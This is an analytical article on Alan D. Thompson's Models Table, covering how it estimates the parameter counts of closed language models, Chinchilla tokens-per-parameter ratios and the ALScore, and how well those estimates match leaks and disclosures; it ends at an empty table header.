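# Alan D. Thompson's Models Table and the tracking of large language model sizes

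## What the Models Table records and where its figures come from

The Models Table is a free public list of large language models, the systems that generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Alan D. Thompson, an Australian commentator on AI, compiles it by hand and publishes it on his website, LifeArchitect.ai. For each model he records its size, the amount of text it was trained on, its release date and a few test scores. He copies these figures when the developer has published them. Most leading commercial developers do not publish their models' sizes, so he estimates them.

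Thompson is a speaker, writer and consultant. *Technical highlights (2025 H1)* (Thompson, 2025) lists keynotes for the accounting firm Ernst & Young and for Devoxx Belgium, a software developer conference. He also writes a newsletter, The Memo, and keeps *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, a dated log of milestones toward artificial general intelligence, or roughly AI that matches people in all areas.

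### Parameters, tokens and experts

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Thompson counts parameters in billions (B), so an entry of 3,000B means three trillion (3T). The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are counted each time the model trains on them, so two passes through the same trillion tokens count as two trillion.

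A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Its size therefore has to be given as two figures, its total parameters and its active parameters, which are those used for any one token. Thompson (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in April 2026, on the table's methodology page with 1.6T total parameters and 49B active ones, so it uses about 3 percent of its parameters for each token.

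Total parameters indicate how much a model can store, while active parameters largely determine how much compute it takes to run. The free table's parameter column lists the total, which affects comparisons between mixture-of-experts and dense models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about four times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, but about an eighth as many active parameters.

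### The table and its companions

The June 2026 copy of the *Models Table* has eighteen columns. Each row starts with the model's name, its developer and a link for trying or downloading it. The next columns give parameters, tokens, the ratio between them, and the ALScore, a rough power rating that Thompson computes from the same two numbers. Four columns hold scores on standard tests: MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, which cover many subjects; GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Other columns cover the main types of training data, the month of announcement, the paper or model card, the architecture, Thompson's notes, and tags for reasoning models and for models that led the field at launch. A coloured mark shows access: green for a model that the public can use, yellow for one that its developer has only demonstrated, and red for one that its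 developer has neither released nor demonstrated.

Thompson gives no start date for the table. The oldest chart on its page is from April 2022, and the file history of *models-table*, his copy on the model- and data-sharing site Hugging Face, goes back to about 2023. An older version of the countdown page gave the count as more than 500 models, and a copy of the *Models Table* from spring 2026 gave it as more than 700. The June copy has more than 800, with numbered rows reaching 886 by the end of that month, and Thompson now advertises more than 900 on his Hugging Face profile. The earliest rows are for the two original Transformer models of 2017, which have 0.065B and 0.213B parameters.

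These are some of the frontier entries in the June 2026 copy:

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 10,000B | Estimate |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5,000B | Estimate |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 3,000B | Estimate |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 3,000B | Estimate |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 2,000B | Estimate |
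| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1,600B | Disclosed |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 1,000B | Disclosed |

Later in June, Thompson added Claude Fable 5, at 6,000B total and 400B active parameters. The estimates are all round numbers, and many repeat. Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 are all listed at 5,000B, and GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 are all listed at 3,000B. Thompson probably made one judgement about each family of models and carried it forward, rather than measuring each model separately.

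The figures also change between copies of the table. The plain-text list of models gave GPT-5 as 300B in the spring copy and 3,000B in the June copy. That list exists for search engines and may have lagged behind the spreadsheet, so the figure may have changed in more than one revision. Still, anyone who cites a figure from the table should give the date of the copy.

Thompson turns the same data into charts, which he collects in *Inside language models (2020–2026 archive)*. The best known charts show each model as a bubble whose area represents its size, and others plot the number of models released per month. He lets anyone reuse them with a citation. An outside website, *LLM Timeline*, builds a chronological index of releases from the table and synchronises it weekly.

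The companion *Datasets Table* covers the text collections used in training. Some are public, such as The Pile and FineWeb. Others, such as the GPT-5 and Claude-3.5 datasets, belong to companies that have not fully described them, so this table also mixes recorded and inferred information.

Organisations can buy a fuller edition. *Models Table Pro (Institutional subscription)* lists its additional columns, which include each model's training hardware, its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) and separate confidence grades for total parameters, active parameters and tokens. Other columns give the calculated hours, cost, energy and carbon emissions of training the model on three generations of Nvidia chips. These calculations use estimates, so if Thompson has the size of a closed model wrong, the dollar figure for training it will be wrong too.

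### How Thompson makes an estimate

Developers used to publish the sizes of their models routinely. Thompson dates the change to around 2023, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, stopped publishing detailed training papers. OpenAI left the model's size out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Since then, figures for leading closed models have nearly always come from leaks, offhand remarks by executives or outsiders' inferences.

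In the table, Thompson's estimates are in italics, and figures that a developer disclosed or that are otherwise on the public record are in regular type. He has used italics this way for years. *What's in my AI?* (Thompson, 2022), a study of the text used to train GPT-3 and similar models, puts disclosed dataset sizes in bold and his own determinations in italics. The distinction is easily lost because numbers are usually copied into articles and other spreadsheets without their formatting.

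An italic figure is the centre of a range. When Thompson prints "2T" in italics, he means roughly 1T to 3T parameters, though he allows that the top could be 4T if the estimate can be off by a factor of two in either direction. He takes the factor of two from Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI, who estimated that OpenAI's o1 model had about 200B parameters and added that the true figure could be half or double that. Thompson doesn't say how likely the true figure is to fall within his range.

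Thompson describes five kinds of evidence, which he calls lenses. One is price. Companies charge for their models by the token, and the cost of producing a token rises with the number of active parameters, so an expensive model is probably a large one. Prices are public, but Thompson treats them as a minor input because nobody outside the company knows the profit margin. Price also bears on active parameters, whereas the free table lists the total, and estimating the total from price requires a guess about how sparse the model is. Sparsity varies widely among models that disclose it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about one in 33 of its parameters for each token, while gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, uses about one in six.

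Test scores are also public. Thompson reasons that a jump in scores from one generation of models to the next has usually come with an increase in parameters and training compute. That may hold within one company's line of models over a short period, but it fails badly across generations. On his own methodology page, gpt-oss-20b, with 20.9B parameters, scored 71.5 on GPQA, while GPT-4o, which came out fifteen months earlier and which Thompson puts at 200B, scored 53.6. In December 2024 Thompson himself retired a chart that ranked models by size. He explained in *Inside language models (2020–2026 archive)* that "Bigger models (more parameters) are not better models", since developers had found other ways to improve results, such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. Scores are therefore probably of little use for estimating a model's size unless they are combined with other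 evidence.

Thompson also considers how large a model a company could have trained and could afford to run, based on its stock of chips, the cloud services that offer the model and the number of people who use it. For Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, he estimated a size of about 3T from the model's test results and xAI's disclosure that its Colossus data centre held more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. He gave Grok-4 the same size because xAI had publicly said that it made the model by further training an existing one. Outsiders can check much of this evidence, at least where companies have made announcements. But hardware indicates little more than a model's maximum possible size, since a company with 100,000 chips can still train a small model.

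The most reliable sizes are for models with public weights, because anyone can download the files and count the parameters. Thompson compares his estimates for closed models with these counts as new open models appear. The comparison is less certain than the counts because it assumes that closed laboratories build their models in much the same way as open ones.

Finally, Thompson relies on what people tell him. He says he has private channels with several laboratories, which give him information that he cannot disclose but that "in some cases directly shapes specific entries". He also weighs rumours, remarks by researchers and executives, and news reports, singling out those from Reuters. Readers with patience can check the public sources but not the private ones, and the italics do not distinguish entries based on confidential remarks from those based on prices and scores. Some of the entries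 that look least supported may therefore be the best informed, but readers cannot tell which.

Thompson publishes no formula for combining the five. He has explained his working for particular models in two papers, *What's in GPT-5?* and *What's in Grok?*, and in special editions of The Memo, some only for paying subscribers. For most rows, then, an outsider can collect much of the same public evidence but cannot reproduce how Thompson weighed it to reach his figure.

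The token column depends on the parameter column. Thompson multiplies his parameter figure by a typical number of tokens per parameter as a first check, then adjusts the result using what the developer has revealed about its hardware, data and training time. An error in the parameter estimate can therefore cause an error in the token estimate.

### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI keeps a database that overlaps with Thompson's table but documents its figures differently. It has records for 3,731 models from every branch of machine learning, the earliest from 1950. Staff set out their evidence in notes fields beside the numbers. The note for Meta's Llama 2-70B, for example, derives the training compute in two ways that a reader can check. Multiplying the chips' speed by the hours of use and by the share of that speed achieved gives 7.7 × 10²³ operations. The standard approximation of six operations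 per parameter per token gives 8.4 × 10²³, about 9 percent more. Notes of this kind accompany 45 percent of the records, more than the 38 percent that have a figure for training compute.

Epoch also labels 95 percent of its records by confidence. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page defines the main labels as 90 percent intervals: "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. For a figure of 2T, those intervals would be 0.7T to 6T, 0.2T to 20T and 0.06T to 62T. Thompson's range of 1T to 3T is narrower than even the "Confident" interval. The comparison is a little unfair to him, since a single Epoch label covers a model's parameters, data and compute, and reflects the least certain of the three, usually compute. Even so, Epoch's example of a "Speculative" record is GPT-4, whose compute its staff inferred from secondhand reporting,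 and many of Thompson's italic entries are based on evidence of that quality.

Epoch AI gives a parameter count for 64 percent of its models and leaves the field empty for the rest, while Thompson has a number for nearly every model he lists. He also updates his table on the day a model launches, whereas Epoch aims to add major models within two weeks. The Models Table is often the only place to find a figure for a new closed model.

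Epoch's notes and labels are free to download and reuse with credit. Thompson's confidence grades, which rise as more independent signals agree on a figure, are part of the paid edition and are not among the columns he describes for his free table. Under the July 2026 licence for *Models Table Pro (Institutional subscription)*, his company, Life Architect Consulting, "makes no warranty as to accuracy", and the customer bears the risk of relying on the data. Customers may publish analysis that draws on the private columns but may not share their raw contents, so a reader who finds one of Thompson's estimates in someone else's report usually can't look up how confident he was in it.

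## Tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla comparison and the ALScore

Thompson calculates two columns of the Models Table, the tokens-to-parameters ratio and the ALScore, from a model's parameters and training tokens. His data dictionary gives the ratio's benchmark as "Chinchilla scaling ≥ 20:1", and he colours each cell from red to dark green as the ratio rises. The benchmark comes from a 2022 DeepMind experiment on how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens. The experiment did not show that a higher ratio is always better, although the colours suggest this.

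### The Chinchilla experiment

Training a dense model takes about six operations per parameter per token, the standard approximation from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For N parameters and D tokens, training compute C is therefore about 6ND. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more.

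Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5B to 500B tokens, and recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. They analysed the results in three ways. They varied the length of training for models of fixed size, they looked for the best model size at each of nine compute budgets, and they fitted a formula to all the runs:

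L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, and the other terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. All three analyses found that the best model size and the best number of tokens both grow as about C^0.5, so a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double its training text. The ratio of tokens to parameters is about 20 in the main projections, which give 20.2B tokens for a 1B model and 21.2T for a 1T model.

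Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, with 70B parameters, on 1.4T tokens. This took the same compute, about 5.76 × 10²³ operations, as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280B parameters and was trained on 300B tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0, and 65.1 against 54.4 on BIG-bench, another large collection of tests. It did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. Because Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, its training data was more likely to include test passages, so its developers put less weight on its lead in predicting standard texts than on these exam-style results.

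Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had reached a different conclusion two years earlier. In their fit, the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should spend most of it on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's training schedule, which was the same for every model and made short runs look worse than necessary. Many of the earlier models also had fewer than 100 million parameters.

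### The GPT-3 example

Thompson (2023) explains the finding by applying it to GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300B tokens with 175B parameters, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300B tokens are enough for a 15B-parameter model (300 ÷ 20), and a 175B-parameter model needs 3.5T tokens (175 × 20), close to the 3.7T that Hoffmann and colleagues projected. By either calculation, GPT-3 missed the 20:1 ratio by a factor of nearly 12, which Thompson gives as 11.

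The arithmetic is right, but neither model would use the same amount of compute as GPT-3. The 15B model would take 2.7 × 10²² operations, less than a tenth of GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³, and the 175B model trained on 3.5T tokens would take nearly twelve times GPT-3's compute. DeepMind asked how best to use a fixed compute budget. Splitting GPT-3's compute at 20:1 gives a model of about 51B parameters trained on about 1T tokens, which is 3.4 times as much text as OpenAI used. Thompson notes at the top of the page that he is leaving compute scaling aside, but his summary makes a claim about it. He says a fixed budget calls for 11 times as much data, which is too high by a factor of more than three.

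### Thompson's list of scaling laws

The same page lists eight "scaling laws" from 2020 to 2024, with ratios from 1.7:1 to 1,875:1. These ratios measure different things, although the list reads like a series of improving answers to one question.

The 1.7:1 ratio that Thompson attributes to Kaplan is only GPT-3's own. Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws in which the best ratio falls as compute rises. Their fit gives about 15 tokens per parameter at a budget of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations and less than one at GPT-3's budget, so OpenAI trained GPT-3 on more text than the fit implied. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions on the same 300B tokens. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, had a ratio of 2,400:1.

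Llama 3's 1,875:1 is also a ratio that a company used. Meta trained the 8B model on 15T tokens. It used about the same amount of text for the larger models, so their ratios are lower. Epoch AI lists the 70B model at 214:1 and Llama 3.1 405B at 38.5:1. Under this entry Thompson quotes a remark, which his summary table credits to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that current models are "significantly undertrained", perhaps by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The remark is about how long a model keeps improving, which is a separate question from how best to spend a budget.

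Thompson gives a ratio of 8:1 tokens per parameter for mixture-of-experts models, from researchers at the University of Warsaw. This is the last in a series of projections that starts at 44:1, and it counts only active parameters. Thompson added a column for total parameters, in which the same projection is 0.12:1. The Models Table counts total parameters, so 0.12:1 is the figure comparable to its ratio column.

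The 190:1 ratio that Thompson calls Mosaic's law comes from *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024), which adds the computation for using a model to the computation for training it. Processing a token in use takes about 2N operations, so the best model is the one that reaches a given loss with the lowest total of 6ND for training plus 2N for every token in use. The answer depends on how much use the developer expects. To match a 7B model that will process 200B tokens, the best choice is a 5.4B model at 68:1. To match a 70B model that will process 10T tokens, it is a 41.6B model trained on 7.92T tokens, or about 190:1. Thompson describes 190:1 as the centre of a range, but it is the result for this one row of the paper's table. When the total is calculated in dollars instead of operations, allowing for how inefficiently chips generate text, the best substitute for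 the same 70B model has 21.5B parameters and 27T training tokens, or about 1,256:1.

The coefficients behind that row are also a problem. Sardana and colleagues took them from DeepMind's fitted formula, which puts the best ratio for a 70B model at 61:1 even without counting any use of the model. In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered part of DeepMind's data from the published charts and found that the formula fitted it badly. DeepMind's reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit agreed with DeepMind's other two analyses and gave a best estimate of 25.6:1, which Thompson rounds to 26:1. Recalculating the 190:1 ratio with the corrected coefficients would probably change it too.

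The remaining entries, 30:1 from DeepSeek and 192:1 from Tsinghua University, are at least estimates of an optimum, but they differ by a factor of about six. DeepSeek reported that the best split of compute between model size and training data depends on data quality, with better text favouring larger models.

### How firm the figure of 20 is

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the DeepMind paper can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2 percent for some models. The best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 under all three. Deliberately multiplying every count by a constant changed the ratio but kept it steady across compute budgets, while adding a constant made it drift as compute grew. They concluded that the main results hold despite sizable errors.

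This is good evidence that DeepMind analysed its runs soundly, but because it reanalyses those same runs, it can't show that other data and designs would give the same number. Newer experiments often give a different one. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports an optimum of about 4.6 tokens per parameter in small runs of 10¹⁸ to 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. *Skaling* (2026) extrapolates from another collection of runs to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about the scale of large models from 2024. At that scale, a Chinchilla-type formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the paper's own method gives 20 to 40. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) supports DeepMind's rule that parameters and tokens should grow together, but leaves the ratio between them to be calculated from fitted coefficients. Twenty tokens per parameter is a reasonable rule of thumb for dense models, but the optimum varies.

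### Why developers train past it, and what the colours suggest

A company trains a model once and then pays to run it every time someone uses it. Sardana and colleagues give the example of a 13B model that will process 2T tokens over its lifetime. Training a 7B model longer to reach the same quality reduces total compute by 17 percent. A smaller model also needs less memory. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that the case for small models gets stronger when a system generates many attempts at each question. The paper mistakenly describes Llama 2 7B as about 290 times over the recommended ratio. Meta trained that model on about 286 tokens per parameter, which is 14 times the recommended 20.

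Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though only their smallest, with 150 million parameters, reached 10,000. Loss kept falling as the ratio rose, so the extra text still helped, but it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios would predict.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that tokens per active parameter have grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and that recent models are at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Thompson records the most extreme ratios. In April 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36T tokens, a ratio of 60,000:1. At 20:1, the same compute could have trained a model of about 33B parameters, but Alibaba presumably wanted one that would run on small devices. A year later Liquid AI reached 80,000:1 with LFM2.5-350M, which has 350 million parameters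 and was trained on 28T tokens.

Thompson colours ratios of 0–7 red, 8–16 orange, 17–499 green and 500–9,999 dark green, which suggests that a higher ratio is better. For a dense model, red does indicate wasted compute, since Sardana and colleagues confirmed that training below 20:1 is wasteful. Dark green usually means that the developer kept the model small to make it easier to run, not that the model is better. Llama 3 8B is dark green and Llama 3.1 405B only green, although Meta spent far more compute on the 405B model.

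### What the ALScore measures

With parameters P and tokens T both in billions, Thompson's formula is:

ALScore = √(P × T) ÷ 300

This is training compute in another form. In the same units, 6ND becomes 6 × 10¹⁸ × P × T, and the ALScore formula makes P × T equal to 90,000 times the score squared. For a dense model, then:

C ≈ 5.4 × 10²³ × ALScore²

Thompson's threshold for a powerful model in mid-2023 was an ALScore of 1, which corresponds to slightly less compute than DeepMind used to train Gopher. Doubling the score takes four times the compute.

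For GPT-3, √(175 × 300) is 229, so the score is 0.76 and the implied compute is 3.15 × 10²³ operations. For Chinchilla, √(70 × 1,400) is 313, so the score is 1.04 and the implied compute is 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The conversion also works for Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger dense model, whose score of 8.4 implies 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the figure Epoch AI lists.

As a measure of power, the ALScore has the same limits as any measure of compute. Gopher scores 0.97, almost the same as Chinchilla, although Chinchilla was clearly the better model. DeepMind's experiment showed that two models trained with the same compute can differ in quality, and the ALScore doesn't capture that difference or reflect better training data or methods. It can separate models whose training compute differs by a factor of a hundred, but small differences in score mean little.

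### Counting total parameters

The link to compute does not hold for mixture-of-experts models. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) points out that the 6ND rule assumes every parameter processes every token. In these models, most parameters process only some of the tokens, so researchers count only the active parameters when they estimate compute. Thompson, however, uses total parameters for both the tokens-per-parameter ratio and the ALScore.

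Thompson lists GPT-4, for example, at 1,760B parameters. Leaked figures, which OpenAI has not confirmed, put it at about 280B active parameters and 13T training tokens. Its ratio of tokens to parameters is about 7:1 using total parameters, which is in the red band, and 46:1 using active parameters, which is well into the green. Counting active instead of total parameters also lowers the ALScore from 15.9 to 6.4 and the implied number of operations from 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 2.2 × 10²⁵. The table below repeats the calculation for models with published sizes, using Epoch AI's figures for parameters and tokens.

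| Model | Ratio by total | Ratio by active | ALScore by total | ALScore by active | Compute overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (leaked figures) | 7 | 46 | 15.9 | 6.4 | 6 times |
| Hunyuan-Large | 18 | 135 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 7 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 | 400 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 18 times |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 | 484 | 13.1 | 2.3 | 31 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 38.5 | 38.5 | 8.4 | 8.4 | none |

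DeepSeek-V3 has a higher ALScore than Llama 3.1 405B when the score is calculated from total parameters, although Meta used about eleven times as much compute to train its model. Kimi K2 falls in the orange band, as if Moonshot AI had trained it on too little text, but it has one of the highest ratios of training tokens to active parameters in Epoch AI's data. The error from counting total parameters grows with sparsity, so comparing old dense models with new sparse ones by ALScore exaggerates the growth in compute.

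Switching to active parameters would correct the compute figure but not the comparison with 20:1, because inactive experts still add to what a model can learn. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites a model with 0.85B active and 17.5B total parameters that matched a 6.1B dense model with less than a seventh of the compute. That paper and *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) both find that the best number of tokens per active parameter rises with the number of experts, so a benchmark from dense models is too low for sparse ones. Thompson avoids the problem in the *Models Table*'s accompanying data-ratio chart by including only dense models, but the table's ratio column is not limited to them.

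### Ratios for undisclosed models

Because Thompson bases his token estimates on his parameter estimates, the ratio for most closed models is partly circular. If he estimates that a model has P parameters and assumes r tokens per parameter, his first token estimate is r × P, and dividing that by P gives back r. That ratio would be the same even if his parameter estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

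Under the same assumption, the ALScore is proportional to P and the implied compute to P², so uncertainty about P carries over into both. If a model is estimated at 2T parameters, with Thompson's bounds of 1T and 3T, its score at 20:1 could range from 15 to 45 and its implied compute could vary ninefold. The results also depend on the ratio chosen. In a 2024 example, Thompson calculated that a 100B model would need 2T training tokens under the Chinchilla ratio but 19T under the Mosaic and Tsinghua figures.

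The ratio carries some information for models whose token counts Thompson has adjusted to fit a developer's disclosures, but the free table doesn't show which models those are. If a dozen closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have similar ratios in the table, the companies may train in similar ways, or Thompson may have started from similar assumptions. Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models are better evidence of how developers train, because most come from published token counts, but they cover only companies that release their weights.

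## How accurate the estimates of undisclosed models have been

Readers can check only a few of Thompson's estimates against outside evidence. The best check is a later disclosure by the developer, but closed laboratories rarely make one. Leaks are more common, though they may be wrong. Readers can also compare his figures with other people's estimates, but agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right.

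### GPT-4 and the leaks

OpenAI did not give GPT-4's size when it released the model in March 2023, and some guesses were far too high. In 2021 the chip company Cerebras had told *Wired* to expect about 100 trillion parameters, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called a popular chart with that number "complete bullshit". Thompson (2023) guessed too low. On release he estimated 80B to 140B parameters, a little larger than DeepMind's image-and-text model Flamingo, and he later wrote of this guess, "I was incorrect."

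Later that month the news site Semafor, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI, reported that GPT-4 had 1T parameters, and Thompson replaced his estimate with that figure. In June a rumour spread that the model combined eight experts of 220B parameters each, or 1,760B in total, which is the figure still in the table. If the rumour is right, Thompson's first guess was too low by a factor of 13 to 22.

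In July 2023 a longer leak described sixteen experts of about 111B parameters each, plus 55B shared parameters, for a total of about 1.8T. Its figures are consistent with each other. With two experts working on each token, about 277B parameters are active, close to the 280B in the leak. Training that many active parameters on 13T tokens takes about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The leak described about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent of their top speed, which would supply between 1.9 and 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. This consistency makes the leak more credible than a total alone would be, although someone inventing it could have done the same arithmetic. The July leak and the June rumour give different numbers of experts, but their total parameter counts are within about 4 percent of each other.

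The GPT-4 entry matches the leaks because Thompson took it from them, so it can't count as a successful estimate. His only estimate made without the leaks was off by more than a factor of ten, unless all the leaks are badly wrong. He made it when laboratories had only just stopped publishing sizes and he had few comparable cases to work from.

Thompson's GPT-4 page still mixes numbers from different stages of this history. It describes GPT-4 as about 5.7 times the size of GPT-3, which is correct for 1T parameters, but 1.76T would make it ten times the size. It lists 16T training tokens, while its breakdown of the likely dataset adds up to 20T, including 17T from YouTube transcripts. Using 16T instead of the leaked 13T raises the tokens-to-parameters ratio from 7:1 to 9:1, which moves the model from the table's red band to its orange one.

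### Grok and the November 2025 disclosure

On 15 November 2025, Elon Musk said in an interview that xAI had based both Grok-3 and Grok-4 on a model with 3T parameters. Thompson presents this as the clearest test of his method. He writes that he had published 3T for each model months earlier and left both figures "unchanged" until Musk confirmed them. He had given Grok-4 the same size as Grok-3 based on xAI's own statements, so the two figures count as one successful estimate.

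Other records make it doubtful that the figures stayed unchanged. On 9 July 2025, the day xAI launched Grok 4, Thompson (2025) told his newsletter's readers in *Special edition* that the model had "around 5T parameters" and 80T training tokens. He called 5T his centre point and said it came from the workings in his papers on GPT-5 and Grok. Yet his methodology page gives 3T as the centre point in Models Table Pro for the same month.

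The free table has had much lower figures. In the spring 2026 copy of the *Models Table*, the plain-text list gave Grok-3 as 928B and Grok 4 as 600B. These figures probably date from before Musk's disclosure, since Thompson is unlikely to have entered 600B after Musk had said 3T. The same list gave Grok-2 as 600B, which was Thompson's estimate on *Grok*, his late 2024 page about the models. He had lowered that estimate to 400B by June 2026.

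Some evidence supports Thompson. The public abstract of his February 2025 paper, *What's in Grok?*, refers to Grok models "measured in trillions of parameters", which fits 3T better than 928B. But the estimate itself is available only to paying subscribers, and he last updated the public page in January 2026, after Musk's remark. He may well have had 3T in the paid table in July 2025, though confirming this would require a dated copy of that table.

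His range would have covered the newsletter's estimate of 5T, which is within a factor of two of the disclosed size, but not 600B, which is too low by a factor of five.

### Revisions between copies

Thompson's revisions are also a test of his error range. Two estimates that are both within a factor of two of a model's true size can differ by at most a factor of four. If a revision changes an estimate by more than that, at least one of the two estimates was outside the range.

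The website *LLM Timeline* copies its sizes from Thompson's table. The eight commercial models below have figures that differ among the site's February 2026 version, the plain-text list from the spring and the June copy of the *Models Table*. The plain-text list often has the oldest figure, although Thompson published that list after February.

| Model | Plain-text list, spring 2026 | Website copy, February 2026 | Models Table, June 2026 | Highest ÷ lowest |
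|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 300B | 1,700B | 3,000B | 10 |
| o3 | 5,000B | 600B | 600B | 8.3 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3,000B | 3,000B | 500B | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 600B | 3,000B | 3,000B | 5 |
| Grok-3 | 928B | 3,000B | 3,000B | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2,000B | 2,000B | 5,000B | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 400B | 400B | 1,000B | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5,400B | 3,000B | 4,500B | 1.8 |

For the first four models, at least one figure must have been wrong by more than a factor of two. These are cases where Thompson revised his estimates, so they make the table as a whole look less stable than it is. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same figures in all three copies.

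GPT-5 has the widest range of estimates. In April 2026 Thompson's summary of the model still gave its size as about 300B parameters, although his table had listed 1,700B by February. By the end of June the summary gave 300B to 3,000B, while the table gave only 3,000B. His estimate of 114T training tokens stayed the same throughout. That works out to 380 tokens per parameter and an ALScore of 19 at 300B parameters, or 38 tokens per parameter and an ALScore of 62 at 3,000B. Both ratios fall in the table's green band, so the cell's colour would not have shown the tenfold change.

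Grok 4.2 shows the risk of assuming that a new model is the same size as its predecessors. Musk disclosed a size of 3T for Grok-3 and Grok-4, and Thompson used the same figure for Grok 4.1 and then Grok 4.2. By June he had cut Grok 4.2 to 500B and listed Grok 4.3 at 500B as well. The lower figure may have come from a social media post that put "Grok 4.20" at roughly 500B and predicted a 1T model within weeks. According to gentic.news, the post contained no technical details or confirmation from xAI. If 500B is right, the table overstated the model's size sixfold for at least part of 2026, but if 3T was closer, the revision made the estimate worse.

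### Estimating size from recalled facts

In April 2026, Bojie Li of the company Pine AI published another way to estimate the sizes of closed models, in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. A model can probably store a skill such as writing code compactly because the same patterns recur, but it can't compress isolated facts this way. A model that recalls more of these facts should therefore have more parameters. Li tested how accurately models answered factual questions, fitted the relationship between accuracy and size on 89 models with public weights, and used that fit to estimate the sizes of closed models. The fit has an R² of 0.917, so it accounts for about 92 percent of the variation among the open models.

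Thompson reproduces Li's results for 30 closed models on his methodology page. Every 4.4 percentage points of accuracy doubles the inferred size, so a small error in a model's score becomes a large error in its estimated size. Li's 90 percent intervals therefore run from about a third of each estimate to three times it, as wide as the range for Epoch AI's "Confident" label. GPT-5.5 scored 71.9 percent, which gives an estimate of 9.7T parameters and an interval of 3.2T to 28.7T. The largest recent open model has 1.6T parameters, so estimates like this one also extrapolate well beyond the sizes at which anyone can check the relationship between accuracy and size.

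The method does fairly well on the closed models whose sizes are public. It estimates 2.1T parameters for Grok-3 and 3.2T for Grok-4, both of which have a disclosed size of 3T. It estimates 685B for Qwen3-Max, though Alibaba described the preview version as having over 1T. All three disclosed sizes fall within Li's intervals. But Li's estimate for Grok-4 is about 50% higher than for Grok-3, even though the two are based on models of the same size. Further training, or reasoning before answering, can evidently raise a model's score without adding parameters.

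Critics on the forum LessWrong have also questioned Li's results. In *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show*, they agree that recall of these facts generally tracks size, and does so better than MMLU or GPQA scores, but they think Li overstates how close the relationship is. They propose changing the questions and the way he calculates accuracy, including removing a floor on the accuracy scores. A reader replied that any scoring formula is arbitrary and that removing the floor badly weakens the prediction of size for the open models themselves. The reader also asked for separate results for each change, to show which one matters. The size estimates for closed models therefore depend partly on scoring choices that researchers still dispute.

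Thompson compares his figures with Li's for four models and finds rough agreement. The list below shows the 22 models that both men cover, from the largest disagreement to the smallest. It omits GPT-5.3 because Thompson includes only the Instant version.

| Model | Thompson, June 2026 | Li, April 2026 | Li's 90 percent interval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
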